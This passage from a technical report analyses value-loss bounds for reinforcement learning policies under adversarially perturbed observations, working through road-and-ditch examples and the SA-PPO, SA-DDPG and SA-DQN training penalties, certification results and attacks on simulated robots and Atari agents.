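The bound depends strongly on how one limits the inner sum. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training language models to write code over several turns, uses a common shortcut: if a function's absolute value is at most C, then changing the distribution by τ changes the function's average by at most 2Cτ. For the raw action values of the second problem, C is 100, so the shortcut gives 200τ instead of the correct 2τ, and the bound is as bad as the straight line. *COBALT* applies the shortcut to the advantages, which here are 0 for the right action and −2 for the wrong one, so C is 2 and the shortcut gives 4τ, twice the correct value.

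For the car with ten-step mistakes, the range limits the loss to 19.1. If the range is known, it therefore guarantees a return of about 81, compared with 100 without an adversary. The curved bound guarantees only −0.5.

### What the identity needs to know

The engineer has to obtain the action values, and a result based on learned estimates of them is not a proof. The identity also combines the unperturbed policy's action values with the states that the perturbed policy visits. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves a counterpart for fixed-length episodes, which combines the unperturbed policy's states with the perturbed policy's action values. Both identities are exact, but each requires either the states or the action values of the policy under attack. An engineer can easily measure the states that the unperturbed policy visits and estimate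 its action values there, but no exact formula uses only those two quantities.

Using the unperturbed policy's action values can overestimate or underestimate the loss. In the first problem, the result would be 200 instead of 100.5. For an underestimate, suppose the road has a soft shoulder. A wrong action on the road still pays +1 but moves the car onto the shoulder. There, the right action pays +1 and returns the car to the road, while a wrong one drops it into the permanent ditch. The unperturbed policy would always steer back from the shoulder, so for that policy both actions on the road are worth 100 and the range is 0. The range on the shoulder is 200, but it gets no weight because the unperturbed policy never goes there. The estimated loss is therefore 0, but the real loss at τ = 0.01 is about 1.9, because the adversary sometimes causes two mistakes in a row.

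So a certificate built on ranges has to limit them in every state the adversary could cause, including states that no ordinary test run would reach. The coupling proof gives the averaged form of the straight-line bound, which avoids this requirement only by counting the full ceiling as lost at the first mistake.

### Published results on tightness

Achiam and colleagues call their 2017 bounds tight, but only in the weak sense that the upper and lower bounds are equal, both zero, when the two policies are identical. Any bound proportional to the divergence has this property, whatever its constant, so it does not show how far the bound is from the true value at τ = 0.01.

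Lobel and Parr prove a much stronger result using two-state processes that are essentially the road and the ditch, with rewards of 1 and 0. In their version, a slightly wrong model of the world moves some probability from the good state to the bad one, whereas here the adversary does. They also show that the traditional simulation lemma is the best possible linear approximation to the exact curve as the model error goes to zero.

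Their appendix covers episodes of a fixed length H without discounting, which is closer to how people score agents in practice. A mistake at step t can ruin only the H − t steps that remain, on average half the episode. With rewards between −1 and 1, the traditional bound becomes τ·H(H+1), about half of what substituting H for the effective horizon would give. For 100 steps and τ = 0.01, the bound is 101, and the largest possible loss is 200. Their exact formula gives 74.5, which is exactly what the car with the permanent ditch loses. The car whose mistakes cost one step loses 2.

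*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, because the 2024 result's dependence on the horizon is tight, improvements must come from a better learning objective and not from a sharper analysis of the simulation error. This holds if the analysis can use only the discount factor, the reward limit and the size of the error. But a lemma in the same paper multiplies the error by half the range of the value function before replacing that range with its worst-case value. When mistakes are repairable, the actual range is small, and an analysis that keeps it gives a much smaller bound.

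The straight-line bound is still common in new work. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses it for two processes whose actions and next states differ by at most 5% at each step. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, its bound is 5 out of a maximum of 10, and it concludes that a 5% change per step can reduce the total value by half. The curved bound for the same numbers is 3.4 (derived here), so a 5% change can reduce the value by about a third, as it would in a road-and-ditch process with these rewards, but not by half.

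*Flow-DPPO* (2026), on training generative models that turn noise into a sample in K steps, has the same excess in its bound. It says the K² term may be "overly pessimistic" and derives a second bound, linear in K, by replacing one of the total-variation distances with its maximum, 1. The second bound is lower for large policy changes or many steps, and the first is lower for small changes, so the paper uses whichever is lower. Like the curve, this stops the drift from adding up to more than 100%, but more crudely.

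### The same split in imitation learning

Mistakes can also be lasting, as with the ditch, in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. The copy makes a small error at each step, and the return lost to these errors can grow with H², where H is the number of steps in an episode. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) traces the factor H² to the learner's inability "to get back on track" after a mistake. It proves that no algorithm can avoid this factor without further assumptions, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can interact with the process while it learns. The proof constructs a process in which the learner loses return in states where it has not seen the expert act, much as the car here loses return through a habit that nothing had corrected.

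With continuous actions, whether the loss can grow faster than H² depends on how one measures a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps when the system may be unstable. For example, a deviation that doubles at every step grows from a millimetre to about a metre in ten steps. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5, because for a deterministic steering policy even the smallest shift gives a total-variation distance of 1, which makes the bound vacuous. But limiting the change in steering angle, as many per-step certificates for continuous actions do, gives no comparable guarantee about the return unless the policy adds noise or the car is stable.

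### As the discount factor approaches 1

Agents often run for a long time, and the natural measure is then the average reward per step. Multiplying a discounted return by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 gives that average. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove that the training bounds of 2015 and 2017 become useless in this limit, because the guaranteed minimum goes to minus infinity while the difference in average reward between two policies is finite. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that this is awkward because the training algorithms based on these bounds work best at discount factors close to 1, such as 0.99 and 0.995.

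The straight-line bound has the same defect. Multiplied by 1−γ, it becomes 2·Rmax·τ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The curved bound, multiplied by the same factor, approaches 2·Rmax, the most that the average reward can fall. The loss in the permanent ditch example does approach this maximum. However small τ > 0 is, the car eventually ends up in the ditch, and its average reward falls from +1 to −1. No bound proportional to τ could stay finite in the limit and also hold for that process.

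Any bound that stays finite must therefore assume that the process recovers. Zhang and Ross assume that every policy can get from every state to every other, which rules out the ditch. They replace the horizon with Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps a policy takes to reach a state drawn at random from those it visits in the long run. It is small if the current state's effect on later states fades quickly. Dai and Gluzman use a related number, an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how much a shift in the state distribution adds up to over time before it fades. They prove that no smaller number can replace it in a bound of this form.

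Both are easy to compute for a ditch with a tow truck. Suppose a car in the ditch has a 10% chance of returning to the road at each step, so that a stay lasts ten steps on average, and let τ be 0.01. In the long run, the perturbed car spends 1/11 of its time in the ditch, about 9.1%. The ergodicity coefficient of the perturbed policy is 1/(0.01 + 0.1), also about 9.1, and multiplying it by τ gives exactly this share. The other bound uses the largest value of Kemeny's constant over all policies, minus 1. This is nearly 10, which occurs when the car almost never errs, so the limit on the share is 10%.

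The average reward of this car falls from 1 to 0.8. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) restates a bound by Boone and Gaujal that also contains no 1/(1−γ). The bound multiplies the change in the model by 1 plus the span of the bias function, which is the total reward a car loses by starting in the ditch instead of on the road. Here the span is 20. The adversary changes the expected reward on the road by 0.02 and the next-state probabilities by 0.02 in total, so the bound is 21 × 0.04 = 0.84. This is about four times the true loss of 0.2, but it does not grow with the horizon.

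The ergodicity coefficient also tightens the bound at γ = 0.99. For the car with the tow truck, the coefficient is 8.4 and replaces one effective horizon, 100, in the second term of the 2017 inequality. This bounds the loss at 18.7, and the actual loss is 18.5. Computing the coefficient requires the transition probabilities under the adversary, which nobody knows in advance. In this process, though, the tow truck comes whatever the car does, so the coefficient is at most 9.2 for every policy and the loss is at most 20.2. For a real car, somebody would have to prove that it recovers within a known time from every place to which false readings could steer it.

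## SA-PPO on simulated robots: from theorem to training penalty

An engineer who cannot prove that a car recovers from its mistakes can still try to reduce the other quantity in the bound, the policy divergence τ. Zhang and colleagues do this during training with SA-PPO, which adds a penalty for changes in the action distribution under false observations to an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, then adjusts the neural network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. It limits how much an update can gain by changing any one action's probability, which keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data.

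The penalty comes from Theorem 5, but several approximations lie between them, and the guarantee does not survive all of them.

### From the bound to the penalty

Theorem 5 limits the value loss to α·τ. Zhang and colleagues replace τ with its limit from Pinsker's inequality, which gives

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α·√(KL/2),

where KL is the largest divergence between the action distributions at a true state and at an allowed false one. This is still a valid bound. For small shifts of a Gaussian it is about a quarter larger than the original.

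In the robot experiments the network computes a mean action μ(s), and the policy adds Gaussian noise whose covariance matrix Σ is diagonal and the same in every state. The divergence is then exactly

KL = ½·(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

To compute the KL, divide each motor's squared shift in mean action by the variance of its noise, add the results, and halve the sum. Suppose a false reading shifts the car's mean steering by 0.2 degrees and its mean throttle by 1 point, and the noise has standard deviations of 2 degrees and 5 points. The two ratios are 0.01 and 0.04, so the KL is 0.025.

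This step is exact, but it makes the bound depend on the policy's action noise. Doubling the noise's standard deviation cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. If an operator turns off the noise after training so that the robot always takes the mean action, the policy becomes deterministic and the bound is vacuous.

The next change is larger. Theorem 5 needs the maximum over all states, which nobody can compute for a robot, so SA-PPO adds up the KL over the states in the training batch, which holds 2,048 steps. A state that is missing from the batch has no weight, however badly the policy behaves there. Zhang and colleagues note that trust region policy optimization, the 2015 training method, made a similar replacement. Theorem 5 as stated no longer applies, but its averaged form does. Let K be the worst-case KL at each state, averaged over the states that the unperturbed policy visits. An average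 of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [2·Rmax/(1−γ)²]·√(K/2).

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, write the penalty as this kind of average and describe KL as a surrogate for the total variation in the bound. (Their averaged bound keeps the printed constant of 2020, which is slightly too small.)

Even the averaged form does not match the training sum exactly, because it gives more weight to early steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps have 10% of the weight in the training sum but 63% of the weight in the visited-state distribution at γ = 0.99 (derived here). A policy that is sensitive just after the start can therefore have a low penalty but a large K.

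The last change concerns the size of the penalty. SA-PPO multiplies the KL term by a weight κ, and Zhang and colleagues try six values from 0.003 to 1.0. They do not derive κ from α, and a calculation shows why nobody would want to. Suppose training maximised the return that the averaged bound guarantees, which is the normal return minus the limit on the loss. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, lowering K from 0.10 to 0.09 would raise this guaranteed return by about 230. That is more than the whole difference between the best and the worst possible return, which is 200. Training would ignore the reward and produce a policy that acts the same way whatever it observes, like the coin flip in the three-state example. PPO's objective counts reward per step, which is a hundredth of the return, so the matching κ would be about 230. The largest value that Zhang and colleagues try is 1.0. (These figures are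 derived here, and the comparison is rough because PPO programs usually rescale rewards or advantages.)

SA-PPO lowers a quantity that appears in a valid bound, by an amount the experimenter chooses by trial and error, so it does not maximise a guaranteed return.

### Searching for the worst observation

For each state in the batch, computing the penalty requires finding the false observation that moves the mean action furthest. Ordinary gradient ascent would start from the true observation and never move, because the squared shift in the mean action is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero.

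Zhang and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step to push the search away from its starting point. SA-PPO takes 10 such steps, each a tenth of the allowed perturbation ε. The search may not find the worst observation, so the KL it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training may then reduce the KL at the observations the search finds but not at worse ones.

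The other method is convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the KL over the entire perturbation set. The true maximum can't exceed this limit, and the limit is a function of the network's weights, so training can lower it directly. However, the limit may be far above the true maximum, in which case training penalizes the policy for changes that no perturbed observation in the set can cause.

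A tighter relaxation takes more computation. The fastest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit in the network and takes about twice as long as an ordinary pass, but its bounds are so loose that training with it is often unstable. Zhang and colleagues combine it with a more precise backward analysis, which can take about three times as long as an ordinary pass. This is practical here because the policy networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units. In both versions, ε grows from zero to its final value during the first three quarters of training, so the policy can learn the task before the penalty reaches full strength.

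A proof of the trained policy's robustness requires the upper bound. A policy trained with SGLD may be at least as robust, but the penalty's value at the end of training cannot be used to prove anything about observations the search did not try.

### The penalty for deterministic policies

Zhang and colleagues adapt the same idea to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains a network to choose a single action in each state. They imagine Gaussian noise of spread σ added to the action, and their Theorem 6, which gives twice the usual total variation, leads to the SA-DDPG penalty

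√(2/π)·(1/σ)·Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖,

where the double bars stand for the ordinary Euclidean length. The extra factor of 2 has no effect on training because κ multiplies the whole expression and the experimenter tunes κ anyway.

This penalty grows in proportion to the shift, whereas the SA-PPO penalty grows with its square. SA-PPO therefore mainly corrects the largest shifts across states and hardly corrects small ones.

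The link to the theorem is weaker than for SA-PPO. Training needs no noise, and Zhang and colleagues remark that the smoothing can be done entirely at test time. Any guarantee then applies to a noisy policy that was never run during training. Unlike SA-PPO, DDPG also draws its states from a store of the last million steps, in a run of two million, so many of them come from earlier versions of the policy. An average over those states is not the average in the bound.

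κ varies across tasks even more than it does for SA-PPO. Zhang and colleagues search values between 0.1 and 3 for two simple tasks and between 30 and 1,000 for three others.

### Results on three robots

The 2020 experiments use simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a full body. The numbers in each observation are rescaled to a common range, and at each step the adversary may then change every number by up to ε. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent for 50 episodes without an attack and for 50 under each of five attacks. The next table gives the average reward without an attack and the lowest of the five averages under attack. The last column is this report's own calculation.

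| Robot and ε | Training | Normal reward | Lowest attacked reward | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 77% |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 | 1,403 | 60% |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 3,704 | 1,224 | 67% |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 80% |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 4,912 | 2,468 | 50% |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 4,487 | 2,076 | 54% |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 884 | 83% |
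| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 6,624 | 6,074 | 8% |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 6,401 | 4,690 | 27% |

The penalty improved reward under attack on every robot and reduced normal reward little or not at all. On Humanoid it raised normal reward, though Zhang and colleagues had not designed it to do so.

The obvious alternative of training on attacked observations did much worse. When the adversary attacked half of the training steps, PPO agents hardly learned to move, and their normal reward fell to 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid.

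Reinforcement learning results vary between training runs, so one good agent is weak evidence that a method works. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each robot and attacked every agent. The median and both quartiles of the attacked reward were higher for SA-PPO. Its normal reward was also consistently higher on Humanoid and hardly dropped on the other two robots. The baseline was fair, because they retuned PPO on Humanoid, raising its reward from about 2,000 with the published settings to about 5,000, and did not tune SA-PPO separately.

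With SA-PPO, SGLD, which comes without a proof, gave a higher attacked reward than convex relaxation, which has one, on all three robots. On Walker2d the difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, as the SGLD agent's attacked reward has a standard deviation of 1,205. With SA-DDPG, SGLD did better on Hopper, but convex relaxation did better on Walker2d and on InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole. A looser bound that penalises harmless behaviour could explain why convex relaxation did not do better in general, but the experiments do not test this.

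The rewards under attack also depend on how strong the attacks were, so the worst case could be lower. In an appendix, a weaker-looking variant of one attack reduces vanilla PPO's reward on Humanoid to 716, below the 884 in the main results. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues attacked vanilla PPO on Hopper again, with a learned adversary, and its reward fell to 636.

### The largest change and the most harmful change

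Two of the five attacks show the difference between how much an action changes and how much damage the change does. At each state, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses SGLD to find the false observation with the largest KL divergence, the same quantity that the SA-PPO penalty minimises.

The robust Sarsa attack (RS) looks for harm. It watches the fixed policy act and trains a second network to estimate the action values Q(s, a), using a standard method called Sarsa. It then searches for the false observation ŝ that makes the policy choose an action with the lowest estimated value in the true state s. A plain estimate often misleads this search because it can jump when the action changes slightly. RS therefore also penalises the second network for such jumps. On Walker2d the attack takes vanilla PPO to 2,225 without this extra term and to 914 with it. (The Humanoid figure of 716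 came from the version without it, so the term does not always help.)

The table shows the average rewards of agents that trained without any penalty.

| Agent | Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| PPO | Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| PPO | Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| DDPG | Ant | 1,487 | 1,473 | 180 | 336 |
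| DDPG | Hopper | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,745 | 606 |
| DDPG | InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG | Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −27.7 | −21.7 |
| DDPG | Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,564 | 959 |

On Walker2d, MAD does no more damage to the PPO agent than random noise, while RS removes four fifths of the reward with perturbations of the same size. The difference is even clearer on the pendulum, where MAD does not reduce the reward and RS makes the agent fail almost at once. If MAD finds the true maximum, its perturbations change the action distribution at least as much as RS's do, yet they do far less harm.

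By the performance-difference identity of the previous section, a change in the action probabilities matters only if it moves probability towards bad actions. Suppose a false reading can shift a robot's ankle torque by half the noise's standard deviation, at no cost, or its hip torque by a tenth, which makes it fall. The ankle shift has a KL of 0.125 and the hip shift 0.005. MAD would choose the ankle and RS the hip. The SA-PPO penalty would also press 25 times harder on the ankle. (This example is derived here.)

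A large divergence therefore need not mean a large loss. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a related result, that the difference between two policies' state-action distributions is at most 1/(1−γ) times the divergence of the policies. There is no general bound in the other direction. If all actions lead to the same next states, two policies can differ as much as possible and still visit the same states. If the actions also earn the same reward, the loss is zero.

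Still, MAD beats RS on Ant and on Reacher, a robot arm that has to hold its tip on a target. RS relies on estimated action values, so when the estimate is poor, a simple search for the largest change in action can be the better attack. On Reacher, a large deviation in almost any direction probably moves the tip off the target. Evaluators therefore run both attacks. Pedley and colleagues still did so in 2025, along with random noise and an attack guided by the value function.

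SA-PPO protects best against MAD, the attack that shares its objective. The Walker2d agent trained with SGLD loses 3% of its reward under MAD and 47% under RS, and the Hopper agent trained with convex relaxation loses 7% under MAD and 67% under RS. The penalty still helps against RS, where the Walker2d agent keeps a reward of 2,606 and the vanilla agent keeps 914. This is consistent with penalizing an upper bound on the lost return. Limiting how much the policy's actions change limits the damage from every attack, including one that chooses the direction of the change well, but it is inefficient because most of the changes it suppresses would have done no harm.

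### Adding up KL along a trajectory

An argument over whole trajectories gives a stronger bound on the value loss in terms of the average KL than going through Theorem 5 does. It lowers the power of the horizon in the bound from 2 to 3/2.

The argument replaces discounting with a random ending. Suppose an episode ends after each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the policy does, and rewards count in full until then. Step t happens with probability γ^t, so the expected total reward equals the discounted return. At γ = 0.99 an episode lasts 100 steps on average.

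Unlike total variation, KL divergence obeys the chain rule, which means that the divergence between two distributions over sequences equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The original and perturbed policies act in the same environment, so only differences in how they choose actions add to this sum. Episodes last 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so the total divergence is at most K/(1−γ), where K is again the worst-case KL averaged over the states that the unperturbed policy visits.

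Because the episode ends at random, its last state follows the discounted visited-state distribution, and its last action is the one the policy takes there. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between two distributions over sequences cannot increase when only part of each sequence is kept. The divergence between the two policies' distributions over states and actions is therefore also at most K/(1−γ). Pinsker's inequality then bounds their total-variation distance by √(K/(2(1−γ))).

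A policy's return is 1/(1−γ) times its average reward over this distribution, and a total-variation distance of x changes an average reward by at most 2·Rmax·x. The result is

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [2·Rmax/(1−γ)]·√(K/(2(1−γ))).

The first factor is the ceiling, which is 200 when γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1. If K = 0.001, the square root is about 0.22, so the bound is about 45. Theorem 5 with Pinsker's inequality and the corrected constant gives a bound of 447 for the same values.

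*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves the step from K to the visited distributions by a shorter route. The divergence between the state-action distributions is the divergence between the state distributions plus K. The state distributions consist of the starting state plus the discounted results of earlier states and actions, so their divergence is at most γ times that of the state-action distributions. Rearranging shows that the divergence between the state-action distributions is at most K/(1−γ). *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same argument. Both papers apply it to learning algorithms, and this report derives its application to false observations.

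Bounds used for training still commonly grow with the square of the horizon. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) bounds the error in an updated policy's estimated return by a constant times the square root of the average KL divergence. The constant grows with the square of the effective horizon, both with discounting and in fixed-length episodes. For 100 steps, it is about 8,100 times a bound on the policy's advantages. Using the chain rule would reduce this factor to about 1,400 (derived here).

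### Why the horizon counts for less

In the coupling proof of Theorem 5, any difference between the actions of the two copies of the car counts as a mistake, even a hundredth of a degree. The policy's own noise can hide such small differences. If a false reading shifts the mean steering by d at every step, the total shift after n steps is n·d. The noise also adds up, but left and right deviations partly cancel, so its spread grows only to σ·√n. The ratio of shift to noise therefore grows with √n instead of n. A KL of 0.001 means d = 0.045σ, so after 100 steps the total shift is about 4.5σ and the noise has a spread of 10σ.

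A small example, derived here, shows that the power 3/2 is necessary. A car starts on the centre line, and its sideways position is the sum of its steering moves. It earns +1 after each move that leaves it right of the line and −1 after each that leaves it left. The policy's moves average zero, except when its observation includes a warning light, when they average 0.045σ to the left. The light never comes on by itself, but the adversary can add it to the observation at every step. The table compares the loss from the starting position with the two bounds, for K = 0.001 and Rmax = 1.

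| γ | Ceiling | Actual loss | Trajectory bound | Theorem 5 with Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 30 | 45 | 447 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 707 | 1,414 | 44,721 |

When γ is close to 1, the loss approaches 71% of the trajectory bound as K shrinks. So no bound that holds for every process and uses only γ, Rmax and K can be much smaller than the trajectory bound.

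This is consistent with the road-and-ditch process in the previous section, which showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The bound there used τ, and without an adversary the policy on the road never chose the wrong action. Raising the probability of a mistake from 0 to τ gives a KL of about τ, which is much larger than 2τ², the smallest KL that Pinsker's inequality allows. For τ = 0.001, the KL is 0.001 and the trajectory bound is 45, above the actual loss of 18.2.

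*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a paper on imitation learning, also compares whole trajectories. It shows that if the expert is deterministic, a certain divergence between the learner's and expert's trajectories is at least the probability that the learner ever departs from the expert's action. The coupling proof uses the same event. The reduction from 2 to 3/2 comes from the policy's noise.

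Which bound is smaller depends on how the changes are spread over the states. If the shift is one standard deviation in one of every 1,000 visited states and zero elsewhere, K is 0.0005 and the trajectory bound is 32. The average total-variation distance is 0.00038, and the averaged straight-line bound is 7.7. If the shift is small and equal in all states, the trajectory bound is instead about eight times smaller than the averaged straight-line bound at γ = 0.99. Both bounds are valid, so an engineer can compute both and use the lower one (derived here).

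The trajectory bound also justifies SA-PPO better than Theorem 5 does. K takes the divergence in the same order as the penalty, from the true observation to the false one, and averages it over the states that the unperturbed policy visits, which is where the training batch comes from. Replacing the maximum with a sum therefore gives the quantity used in this stronger bound, apart from the weighting of early steps.

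### What the trained policies certify

Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the KL of a trained policy. The next table gives their values for vanilla PPO and SA-PPO. The last column, derived here, gives the resulting trajectory bound for SA-PPO with Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor they used in training. It treats each published value as an average over visited states.

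| Robot | KL limit, PPO | KL limit, SA-PPO | Trajectory bound (ceiling 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.123 | 496 |
| Walker2d | 31.56 | 0.098 | 443 |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.529 | 2,657 |

The penalty reduced the KL limit K by a factor of about 260 on Hopper, 320 on Walker2d and 260,000 on Humanoid, but none of the results guarantees any return. The trajectory bound is below the ceiling only if K is below 2(1−γ), which is 0.02, and the Hopper policy's K is six times that. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the ceiling, K would have to be 0.0002. For the Hopper policy, that is a reduction by a factor of about 600, which means its mean action would have to shift about 25 times less for the same action noise.

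Switching to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does not help. It limits the total variation to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which never exceeds 1, so the bound can't exceed the ceiling. But for Hopper the divergence over a whole trajectory is about 12, which puts the bound at 199.9996, almost equal to the ceiling.

The true KL may be much lower than these limits. Zhang and colleagues computed the SA-PPO values by interval bound propagation, the loosest relaxation, and used a tighter method for vanilla PPO. They note that a larger κ gives a tighter certificate but lowers performance. Even if the limits were ten times too high, the Hopper and Walker2d bounds would be 157 and 140. A policy guaranteed to lose at most 70% or 80% of the ceiling may still lose all of its reward.

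The published certificates for SA-DDPG limit how much the action can change, on a scale from −1 to 1 for each motor. On Hopper the limit averages 0.050, compared with 2.612 for vanilla DDPG. The figures are 0.181 and 3.972 on Ant, and 0.169 and 2.484 on Walker2d. A false observation can therefore hardly change what the SA-DDPG robot does at any one step, but turning these limits into a return certificate requires adding noise to the actions. Reducing K to 0.0002 on Hopper would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 2.5 (derived here), which is 2.5 times the largest possible action, and the robot would not walk with that much noise.

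The pendulum results show that a per-step limit can be a poor guide to the return. The penalty lowered the limit on the action's change only from 0.992 to 0.787, still more than a third of the action's whole range. But the agent trained with convex relaxation kept its full reward of 1,000 under all five attacks, while the vanilla agent fell to 92 under the RS attack.

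## SA-DQN on Atari games: from certified actions to certified return

For the simulated robots, certifying the return required adding far too much noise to the actions. An agent that chooses from a short list of actions avoids this problem. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes a game screen s as input and estimates the return Q(s, a) after taking each action a. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

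This policy is deterministic, so τ(s) is 0 if no false screen in B(s) changes the chosen action and 1 otherwise. τ(s) can be 0 with a few discrete actions, unlike with steering angles. If it is 0 in every state, Theorem 5 limits the value loss to 0.

Zhang and colleagues train for this outcome with SA-DQN, their third method. They test it on four Atari games (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner) against an adversary that can change every pixel by up to ε = 1/255, or one brightness level.

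### The hinge penalty

Total variation itself cannot serve as a training penalty here. It jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. SA-DQN penalises the scores instead:

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

Here a* is the action that the agent takes at the true screen s, and c is a small positive constant. The inner maximum is the largest value, over all allowed false screens and rival actions, of the rival's score minus the score of a*. Suppose "up" scores 5.0 and "stay" 4.6 at the true screen, and on the worst false screen they score 4.8 and 4.9. The penalty is then 0.1, and training raises the score of "up" relative to "stay" on that screen. Once "up" leads every rival by at least c on every allowed screen, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect.

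Unlike the SA-PPO penalty, the SA-DQN penalty ignores changes that leave the order of the actions the same. For example, every action's score can fall by 2 without increasing the penalty. The penalty also discourages changes to the network's currently preferred action, whether that action is good or bad. An agent that presses the same button on every screen can have the lowest possible penalty, so the share of certified actions is informative only alongside the reward.

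As in SA-PPO, training can either search for the inner maximum, here by projected gradient descent (PGD), or bound it from above by convex relaxation. On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for plain DQN, 40 with PGD and 50 with convex relaxation.

### Certifying one frame

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output 0 otherwise. Suppose the false screens can move a unit's input anywhere between −1 and 2. The relaxation allows any output between the unit's graph, which is a bent line, and a straight line above it that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 2 at an input of 2. This region contains every true output and some impossible ones. For example, at an input of 0 it allows any output up to 0.67, but the true output is 0. With straight-line limits in every layer, a program can work back from the scores to the pixels and compute an upper bound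 on a score difference.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) rather than to each score separately. Suppose a brighter screen raises all the scores equally, so that "up" ranges from 4 to 6 and "stay" from 3.6 to 5.6. The ranges overlap, but "stay" always scores 0.4 less than "up". The frame has a certificate if the upper limit on the difference is at most 0 for every rival action.

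A frame can lack a certificate because some perturbed screen changes the action or because the relaxation is too loose to rule this out, so an uncertified frame is not necessarily vulnerable.

### The results of 2020

For agents trained without the penalty, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level cut the reward from 21 to −21 on Pong (the best and worst possible scores), from 34 to 0 on Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist. The table gives the results for SA-DQN, averaged over 50 episodes. At each frame, the attack uses a ten-step PGD search to look for a screen that changes the action. The certified share is the proportion of actions that no allowed perturbation can change.

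| Game | Training | Normal reward | Attacked reward | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| | Convex | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0 |
| | Convex | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0 |
| | Convex | 1,235 | 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0 |
| | Convex | 44,638 | 44,732 | 0.475 |

On the robots, gradient search gave SA-PPO higher rewards under attack than convex relaxation did. On the Atari games, convex relaxation did at least as well as gradient search under attack in every game, but it lowered the normal reward on Freeway by four points.

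### When the episode cannot change

Suppose a game is deterministic and every frame of one episode played without an adversary has a certificate. Then no allowed perturbation of the first frame changes the agent's action, so the game moves to the same second frame. The same argument applies to each later frame, so an adversary can't change any action or reward in the episode.

This guarantee holds against every adversary, including one that plans ahead and knows the network. It requires certificates only for the frames of the ordinary episode, because the adversary can never move the game off that path. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every frame of their test episodes, and therefore the total reward of those episodes. A published share of 1.000 for certified frames does not prove this by itself, since rounding to three decimals could hide one uncertified frame in 2,000.

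Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can check all of the games' random starting conditions, so the guarantee covers only the ones that are checked. They compare this with image classification, where certified defences give guarantees only for the images in a test set.

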